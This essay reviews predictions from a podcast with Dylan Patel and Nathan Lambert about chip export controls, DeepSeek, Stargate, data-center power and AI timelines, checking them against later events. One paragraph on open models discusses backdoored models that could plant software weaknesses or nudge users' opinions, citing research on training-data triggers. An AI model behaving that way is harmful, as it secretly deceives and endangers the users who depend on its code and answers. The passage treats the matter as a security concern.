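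It is hard to say how much the threat mattered. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the trade deal for TSMC's latest expansion, but in the same release TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says the investment is meant to meet demand from American customers. He had given the same reason in January, when the company brought its second fab forward from 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Demand explains why TSMC needed more fabs, but the company could have met that demand from Taiwan, so politics probably had some influence on where it built them.

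American dependence on Taiwan has since grown. *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Taiwan's exports to the United States rose 78 percent in 2025, to $198 billion.

Intel is the only American company that develops leading chipmaking processes itself, and Patel said it needed to be "saved somehow". The US government apparently agreed, and took a stake in Intel in 2025. But Patel thought Intel struggled with the last stage, producing many different chips at high yield and serving outside customers well. The government's stake can't fix that directly, and it is not yet clear whether the rescue will work.

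### Do chip controls make war more likely?

Patel called a Chinese move against Taiwan "the big risk" of export controls. He reasoned that if China can't have the best chips, its leaders may decide that nobody should. They could invade Taiwan, blockade it or subvert its democracy, and he thought this would hurt the rest of the world "far more than it hurts them".

The guests then gave reasons to doubt that last claim. Lambert noted that China's economy depends on exports. Patel added that the United States would close the Strait of Malacca, the route for much of China's imported raw material. If so, China would suffer enormously, and the controls would have to make its leaders willing to accept that suffering.

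Patel's view has serious scholarly support. *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), by the political scientist Dale Copeland, argues that trade keeps the peace only while states expect it to continue. A dependent state that expects to lose vital supplies may fight sooner rather than later, as Japan did in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. But Japan faced a deadline because its navy needed oil and its stocks were running down, whereas a shortage of AI chips sets no such deadline. Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad for most of the period since the episode. The Chinese government turned away H200s that it could legally buy, so it is unlikely to start a war over restricted chips.

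Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than TSMC. If every export rule disappeared, China's leaders would still want the island for political reasons, and American military power would still deter them. Chips are more likely to affect the timing of an attack than the desire for one. The less China relies on TSMC, the less it loses if the island's fabs are destroyed. TSMC's Arizona fabs reduce the damage China could do to the United States by attacking, but may also reduce America's reasons to defend Taiwan.

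By early December 2026 China had neither invaded nor blockaded Taiwan, and Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen two weeks earlier on friendly terms. This is weak evidence against Patel, who said only that China could "potentially" act. Even if the risk were a few percent a year, two years would usually pass without an invasion or blockade.

### Does a dominant power keep the peace?

Patel told Fridman it was "an objective fact" that the world is most peaceful under a dominant power. He cited Rome, the strong Chinese dynasties and the United States in recent decades. He concluded that America's task was to lead in AI to keep its position.

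Some scholars agree with much of this. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that America's lead after the Cold War was so large that no other power had reason to challenge it, which removed the main cause of great-power war. Patel's worry about China is close to A. F. K. Organski's earlier argument, in *World Politics* (1958), that the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger approaches the leader's strength.

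Others dispute the premise. Kenneth Waltz held that a world of two superpowers is the most stable, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro accepted that a single superpower prevents wars between great powers, but argued that it makes wars with and among weaker states more likely. By then, the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Nuclear weapons and trade might also explain the absence of great-power war since 1945, and a handful of empires is too small a sample to separate the causes.

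Patel's claim is therefore a contested theory. He also doubted that leadership ever changes hands peacefully. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power threatened a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. That supports Patel's pessimism, though the other four show that war can be avoided. Even if dominance brings peace, trying to preserve it may not be safe, since the attempt may convince the challenger that its chances are getting worse.

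### China's electricity and its priorities

Patel said that a shortage of power was the main thing slowing American data-center construction, so China, which has plenty of electricity, could build the world's largest data center faster if it had the chips. One of his illustrations, that China has a steel mill as large as the entire American steel industry, was wrong, though one Chinese company, Baowu, does make more steel than the United States.

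Chinese builders have since shown some of this speed. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis reported on a wind-powered campus in Inner Mongolia, planned for 800 megawatts, where builders had completed 120 megawatts within a year. At the 1,400 watts per chip that Patel used for American clusters, 120 megawatts would run about 86,000 GPUs. The campus is large, but even its full planned capacity is only about a third of the 2.2 gigawatts that Patel gave for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas. This doesn't refute Patel's claim, which assumed access to chips that China still lacks. The claim remains undecided, and the part about electricity is still plausible.

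Patel was less convincing about China's leaders. He said it was not clear that they had made AI a priority, and noted that DeepSeek had met the country's second-ranking official but not Xi. This may have been fair when he said it, but it was out of date within weeks, because Xi met Liang that same month, February 2025.

Patel also said that China had just released an AI subsidy of a trillion RMB, "roughly $160 billion", and compared it with a year's spending by Microsoft, Meta and Google. At the exchange rate of the time, a trillion RMB was closer to $140 billion. The money may also have been bank financing over several years, which borrowers have to repay. The announcement showed official interest in AI, but spread over five years the money would come to about $28 billion a year, far below the American companies' spending.

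### How far the two economies have separated

Lambert said that export controls were "pointing towards a separate future economy" and would be hard to unwind. Patel expected the divergence to continue, citing Chinese measures such as limits on gallium and a ban on selling batteries to an American drone company. He also said the controls had slowed Chinese companies' work on 5-nanometer chips but led them to speed up on the older, simpler chips used in cars and keyboards, in case the United States cut those off next. If China dominates the supply of these older chips, it will gain leverage of its own.

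China's controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, fit this forecast. The trade truces of 2025 and 2026 fit it less well, since both governments backed away from a complete break. China was still among America's three largest trading partners in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although by that November America's monthly trade with China was only $2.5 billion more than its trade with Taiwan. The forecast has partly held, since the two countries have separated in advanced chips, with some reversals, but much ordinary trade continues.

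### Open models after R1

Lambert thought that open models would continue to be released whatever the United States decided. He said that if American companies stopped releasing them, someone in another country would build them. He asked how many organizations in the world could afford to spend a hundred times DeepSeek's $5 million, implying that many could.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which Lambert called "a major reset". The license allows any commercial use and lets people train other models on R1's outputs. Meta's Llama license forbids certain uses and requires companies to display the Llama name. Lambert said R1 was the first model clearly at the frontier to combine open weights with such permissive terms. Patel was amused that he could pass off a cheap copy of the Chinese model as his own, but not a copy of Llama.

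American open models were competitive at the time. Lambert's institute had just released Tülu 3, a version of Llama with the institute's own post-training, and he said it averaged about 80 on ten tests. He put V3 at 79 without the safety test and about 70 with it. Those numbers can't all be right, because even a safety score of zero would have lowered V3's average only to 71. The comparison still suggests that V3 was about as capable as Tülu and much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

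The main part of Lambert's forecast has held so far. After R1, DeepSeek released more models that outsiders could run on their own hardware, including V4. By November 2026, American companies were using Chinese models widely enough for the chairs of two House committees to publish a report on it. Lambert's claim about what would happen if American releases stopped remains untested because they continued.

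The security risk depends on how a company uses a Chinese model. DeepSeek's app sends what users type to DeepSeek. A company that downloads the weights can instead run them on a machine with no internet connection, so DeepSeek receives nothing. Patel worried about subtler harm, such as a model that inserts a weakness into the software it writes or nudges its users toward certain opinions. Lambert cited research by Anthropic in which phrases planted in the training data later triggered different behavior. Neither guest thought DeepSeek had done this. Tests can catch some hidden behavior but can't prove a model has none, so the worry is reasonable even without evidence against any company.

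Lambert was less confident about the economics. Anyone can improve open-source software and share the result, but improving a language model takes expensive computing, so its makers get little back from releasing it. He said this made open-source AI "mostly an ideological mission" for now. Both guests also thought that releasing models helps companies recruit, which gives Chinese labs a practical reason to continue.

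### Distillation and the law

Days before the episode came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, involves training one model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many prompts. Lambert said this was standard practice and that his own team used OpenAI's outputs for research. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to build competing models this way, but a third party who never agreed to those terms can train on outputs that someone else has posted online.

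Distillation is hard to prove from a model's behavior. A model's output may identify it as ChatGPT because its training data included ChatGPT's answers from the public internet. Lambert's own models named OpenAI as their maker unless his team specified otherwise.

Distillation also can't explain everything DeepSeek achieved. It can supply good examples for post-training, which saves money on human writers, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for each token. Most of V3's savings came from that reduction. Patel similarly said that DeepSeek's efficiency would be impressive even if OpenAI was right.

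Asked whether distillation was illegal, Lambert said that it might break contracts but that "No one's going to jail for this, ever." In September 2026 a US government advisory named six Chinese companies over the practice. That is a much stronger official response than he seemed to expect, but an advisory is not a criminal charge, so the prediction remains undecided. Because he said "ever", it can never be fully confirmed. Its failure might also be disputed, since prosecutors could charge someone with fraud for using false identities to get access to a model, and Lambert could fairly answer that he meant training on the outputs.

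## Stargate, giant clusters and the arrival of powerful AI

Distillation can copy some of a strong model's abilities, but someone has to train that model first. By 2025 the leading companies trained such models on megaclusters, very large groups of AI chips linked closely enough to train a single model. Patel's company tracks their construction through satellite photos and permit filings, and in the episode he discussed at length the power and money they need.

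### Why training gathers chips in one place

In each training step, groups of chips process different shares of the data and calculate a correction for every weight in the model. The groups then combine their corrections and update the weights. No group can start the next step until this is done, so a slow link delays the whole cluster. In a model with a trillion weights, one step's corrections take up two terabytes at two bytes each. Two sites would need 16 terabits per second of capacity in each direction to swap them within a second.

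Inference doesn't have this problem, because a company can answer each user's question separately. It can use whatever data centers it has, even if they are in different cities.

Distance matters less for training than the capacity of the links. Patel said Google trained models across data centers about 30 miles apart, a distance light travels through fiber in a quarter of a millisecond. He thought this gave Google the biggest cluster in the world at the time, while Elon Musk's xAI had the biggest on a single site.

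Power use also fluctuates during training because chips draw less while they wait for the exchange. According to Patel, Meta's engineers wrote a setting that makes idle chips calculate meaningless numbers to keep the load steady. Musk used batteries for the same purpose. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that his second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of them, enough to run all its computing for about six hours.

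### From 20 megawatts to a gigawatt

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At 400 watts each, the chips drew 8 megawatts (MW). Patel put the total with servers and other equipment at 15 to 20 MW, an ordinary size for a data center. Two years later, several companies had clusters of about 100,000 H100s. With its supporting equipment, each H100 needed up to 1,400 watts, or 140 MW for a whole cluster.

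Patel forecast clusters of 500,000 to 700,000 GPUs by 2026. Nvidia's next chips, Blackwell, draw 1,200 watts each, so clusters of that size would need 600 to 840 MW before overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* and Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's data, show how far companies had got by November 2026. The table converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same raw computing speed.

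| Site | Users | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic, with Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Below 824 MW | 769,000 |
| Pryor, Oklahoma | Google | Below 824 MW | 637,000 |

Epoch AI estimates these figures partly from visible cooling equipment. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

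Patel's forecast was correct if Amazon's chips count, but narrowly missed if only Nvidia's do. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes chip counts from a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and they add up to about 440,000. Abilene has about 400,000. Both totals fall short of 500,000, although the chips use at least as much power as Patel's figures implied, because each needs about 2,100 watts including its server and network. New Carlisle probably passes his range. Patel expected Anthropic and Amazon to use Amazon's Trainium 2 chip, which is about two thirds as fast as an H100, and at that speed the site would need about 1.2 million of them.

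Meta had no site in Kiplinger's top five. Epoch AI's *Changelog* puts Meta's Prometheus site at a million H100 equivalents when finished, and Meta plans a larger one, Hyperion, for 2028. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX plans to go faster still, with about 13 gigawatts (GW) in 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is possible, but they counted only 3.6 GW under construction in early November.

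### What the clusters are for

Patel said that megaclusters "make no sense for inference", because a company would be paying for fast links that the work doesn't need. More than 60 giant sites hold only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that in September the two companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW to meet immediate demand. Patel had sites of that size in mind for inference.

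But the labs wanted small sites partly because their giant ones were late, and a company short of chips will serve customers with whatever chips it has. Anthropic, which has many customers to serve, has rented capacity at both of SpaceX's Colossus sites since May 2026, according to Cleanview. None of these companies publishes how it divides its chips between training and inference, so the claim remains unsettled.

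Patel also expected post-training to eventually account for most training computation. He said internet text was running out, while a model can practice indefinitely on tasks that software can check. DeepSeek's published figures show a move in that direction. Post-training took 0.2 percent of V3's chip hours, and R1's training added about 5 percent. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek reported using more than 10 percent as much computation for post-training as for pre-training. That is a steep rise but still far from most of the total, and DeepSeek has fewer chips for post-training than the American leaders, so this forecast is also undecided.

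### Whether Stargate had the money

OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate with President Trump in January 2025, promising $500 billion for American data centers. Musk, a rival of OpenAI's head Sam Altman, said the money didn't exist. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, quoted Musk's claim that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion.

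Patel agreed with Musk that Stargate didn't yet have the money, but thought it probably would. OpenAI owed the venture $19 billion, he said, and didn't have it. SoftBank would have to sell part of its stake in the chip designer Arm. Oracle could contribute tens of billions, but had signed nothing that obliged it to. Patel expected OpenAI to release better models and investors to pay once it did.

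Patel's calculation for the first campus, in Abilene, started from a power supply of 2.2 GW, of which 1.8 GW would reach the chips. Oracle had offered the site to Musk, who found it too slow. The company was already building the first section, for 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at about $1 billion for the buildings and $5 billion to $6 billion for servers, or $50,000 to $60,000 per chip. Each chip uses 2,100 watts, so 1.8 GW would run about 860,000 of them. Their servers would cost $43 billion to $51 billion, which fits Patel's estimate of $50 billion.

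He got from there to Stargate's first $100 billion by adding the cost of housing, powering and running the servers, so the figure is a total cost of ownership rather than an investment. Electricity would account for only about $5 billion of the second $50 billion, assuming 2.2 GW of continuous use for five years at five cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $1 billion a year. The rest must be buildings, maintenance, financing and the owners' profit. Patel thought only the first section, the 100,000 GB200s, had secure funding.

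### What OpenAI got

The money for Abilene did come. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by November, bringing the campus to 824 MW and its capital cost to $31.2 billion. It also estimates that the first two buildings, with about 100,000 chips, cost $7.8 billion, somewhat more than Patel's figure of $6 billion to $7 billion.

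However, OpenAI has less than half of the 1.8 GW that Patel described. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped an expansion after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle called the reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", but Tom's Hardware pointed out that Oracle's statement didn't address whether it had given up the expansion lease. Three weeks later, O'Brien (2026) reported that Microsoft was taking over the project. Microsoft's part is 900 MW, so the complex, now with two tenants, should still reach about 2.1 GW, close to Patel's figure.

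Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* cited a source who said OpenAI would get the lost capacity at another campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites in April, with more than 9 GW planned by 2029, but only Abilene was running. The next site, in nearby Shackelford County, Texas, had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. The largest, in New Mexico, may be delayed by a year or two because of problems with its gas supply, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), which cited SemiAnalysis. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI also leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank subsidiary in August.

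Building the seven sites at Abilene's cost per megawatt would take roughly $240 billion, about half the announced sum. The 10 GW campus would bring the total to around $500 billion if OpenAI's landlord finishes it.

More than a year after its announcement, the joint venture itself had no staff, The Decoder reported, and lenders had refused to finance data centers that OpenAI would own. OpenAI now leases its computing power and calls Stargate an "umbrella term", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. Leasing moves much of the risk to Oracle, which carries more than $100 billion of debt and in February announced plans to raise up to $50 billion more. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’* that Oracle's shares fell after it said it was confident OpenAI could pay. So Musk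 was right that the money was not there in January 2025, and Patel's belief that it would come has proved partly correct.

### Where the electricity comes from

Patel said American companies would burn gas rather than wait for the grid, because power makes up less than 20 percent of a cluster's cost. If the $31.2 billion of equipment and buildings at Abilene last five years, each day they sit idle waiting for power wastes about $17 million.

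This is still true. At least three of the seven Stargate sites use their own gas plants, and in November Texas approved 620 gas engines totaling 2.6 GW at the Shackelford County site, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview Newsletter. But civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI over gas turbines they said it ran without permits, and Texas's governor-elect campaigned on pausing permits for data centers.

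Patel put data centers at 2 to 3 percent of US electricity and expected 10 percent by 2028 to 2030. His starting figure was too low. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a US Department of Energy report that gives 4.4 percent for 2023 and projects 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Americans use roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so going from 4.4 to 10 percent means adding about 26 GW of constant demand. Stargate's seven sites and SpaceX's plan for 2027 alone total 22 GW. The outcome of Patel's forecast isn't known yet, but it looks likely to prove right if most of these projects get built.

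### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Patel cited the Jevons paradox in response to investors who had sold Nvidia's shares after R1's release. The paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can raise total use of it, but this happens only if demand rises enough. If the price of a token falls to a tenth, people must buy more than ten times as many tokens before spending rises.

Patel's evidence was that Amazon had raised its rental price for H100s since V3 came out, and Lambert said his team had struggled to find even 16 or 32 of them. A few weeks of scarcity proves little, but spending since then has gone the way they expected. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to a 2026 Tom's Hardware report. Their plans for 2026, as Fortune gave them in October, add up to as much as $740 billion:

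| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |

The forecast that total demand would rise has therefore held. It is less clear that falling prices caused the rise, since the models also became much more capable and companies may be buying chips in the hope of future revenue. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the build-out had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Patel said that if AI revenue fell short, the spending would "blow up".

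He expected Nvidia's revenue to grow from "a hundred something billion" dollars to "200 something billion" in 2025, and said it could nearly double again in 2026. Nvidia's revenue was $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and about $216 billion in the next. His 2025 forecast was therefore correct, though growth of 65 percent is well short of doubling. His 2026 forecast would require revenue of around $400 billion in the year ending January 2027, and that result is not yet known.

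### Nvidia's rivals

Patel admired Google's AI chips, called TPUs, but doubted that Google would sell them. He said that search earned Google hundreds of billions of dollars and that the company had never released most of the software that made TPUs pleasant to use.

That doubt now looks mistaken. By the end of October 2026, a site called Anthropic Lake Mariner had 125,600 of Google's latest TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Epoch AI estimates that the site gets about 13 percent more computing per watt than Abilene gets from Nvidia's chips, at a cost about 11 percent lower. Those differences are smaller than the likely errors, but they suggest that TPUs are at least competitive. Even if Google leases the chips rather than selling them, it is supplying them in bulk to a company whose models compete with its own.

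Patel later argued in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the biggest gains come from designing models and chips together, and that OpenAI's sparser models and Anthropic's denser ones suit different hardware. A lab that designs its models around a TPU has less reason to care that most of the world's software runs on Nvidia.

He was also doubtful about AMD, saying its hardware was better than Nvidia's in many ways but its software was "really bad". His doubts have held up so far. AMD has signed up large customers, including OpenAI, but the giant sites filled without Nvidia's chips have used Amazon's and Google's.

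### When powerful AI arrives

Fridman pressed both guests on when powerful AI would arrive, meaning AI that could do most expert work on its own, well enough to shift military and economic power. Lambert disliked predicting specific abilities. He noted that the heads of AI companies had been saying "two years" for a while and had their own incentives, so he added a few years to their forecast and estimated 2030 or a little after.

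Patel thought someone might have the capability in 2027 or 2028 but be unable to afford to use it much. An ordinary ChatGPT question cost cents, while solving one puzzle with o3 had already cost dollars. He expected harder tasks to cost thousands or even hundreds of thousands of dollars, and there would be too few chips and too little power to run them everywhere.

This fits poorly with his own chart of falling prices. At a tenfold drop each year, a $100,000 task would cost $100 three years later. Patel's expensive period could then end around 2030 or 2031, close to Lambert's date, in which case the two men disagreed less than it seemed. That period still matters, because a government or army could pay the early price when most companies couldn't. This is one reason the case for export controls depends so heavily on timing.

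OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) offers some evidence. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, which most employers can't afford. This looks like an early version of what Patel described, although list prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models.

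### The first startling result

In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by its 37th move in one game, which no expert expected. Fridman asked what the equivalent would be for reasoning models. Lambert said it would be a scientific discovery. Patel expected something simpler, in computer use or robotics, because those offer endless tasks with checkable results. For example, a model might learn to win hundreds of thousands of real followers online. He also thought models would solve mathematics quickly, but that this wouldn't amount to intelligence.

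Lambert's answer has held up, if mathematics counts as science. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

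Patel's reasoning has held up better than his example. He said this kind of training works where a computer can check the answer, and mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check. Agents have also become much better at using computers, as OpenAI's figures show, but they improved gradually, and it's hard to point to a single result comparable to move 37.

These proofs changed some forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is not the guest on this episode, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. The researcher Ege Erdil was much less swayed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published two weeks later,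 he estimated about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

They can look at the same proofs and disagree because mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, unlike most expert work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent in writing the code that serves models, so ability doesn't carry over evenly between kinds of work, even within one company. But the odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. If they kept rising at that rate, agents would complete 90 percent of such tasks by early 2028, within Dylan Patel's window. That projection rests on only two data points, and an expert's job also includes projects that last for months.

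Success rates on longer work that is harder to check would be better evidence on this question than more theorems. If agents can finish most month-long projects in law, engineering and laboratory science by the end of 2028, for less than an expert's pay, then Lambert's date was too late and Dylan Patel was wrong about the cost. If they can do it only at many times that pay, Patel was right about both the date and the cost. If they keep proving theorems but still fail at most of those projects, Erdil's date of 2040 will seem much more reasonable than it does to people who have just seen the Riemann hypothesis resolved.
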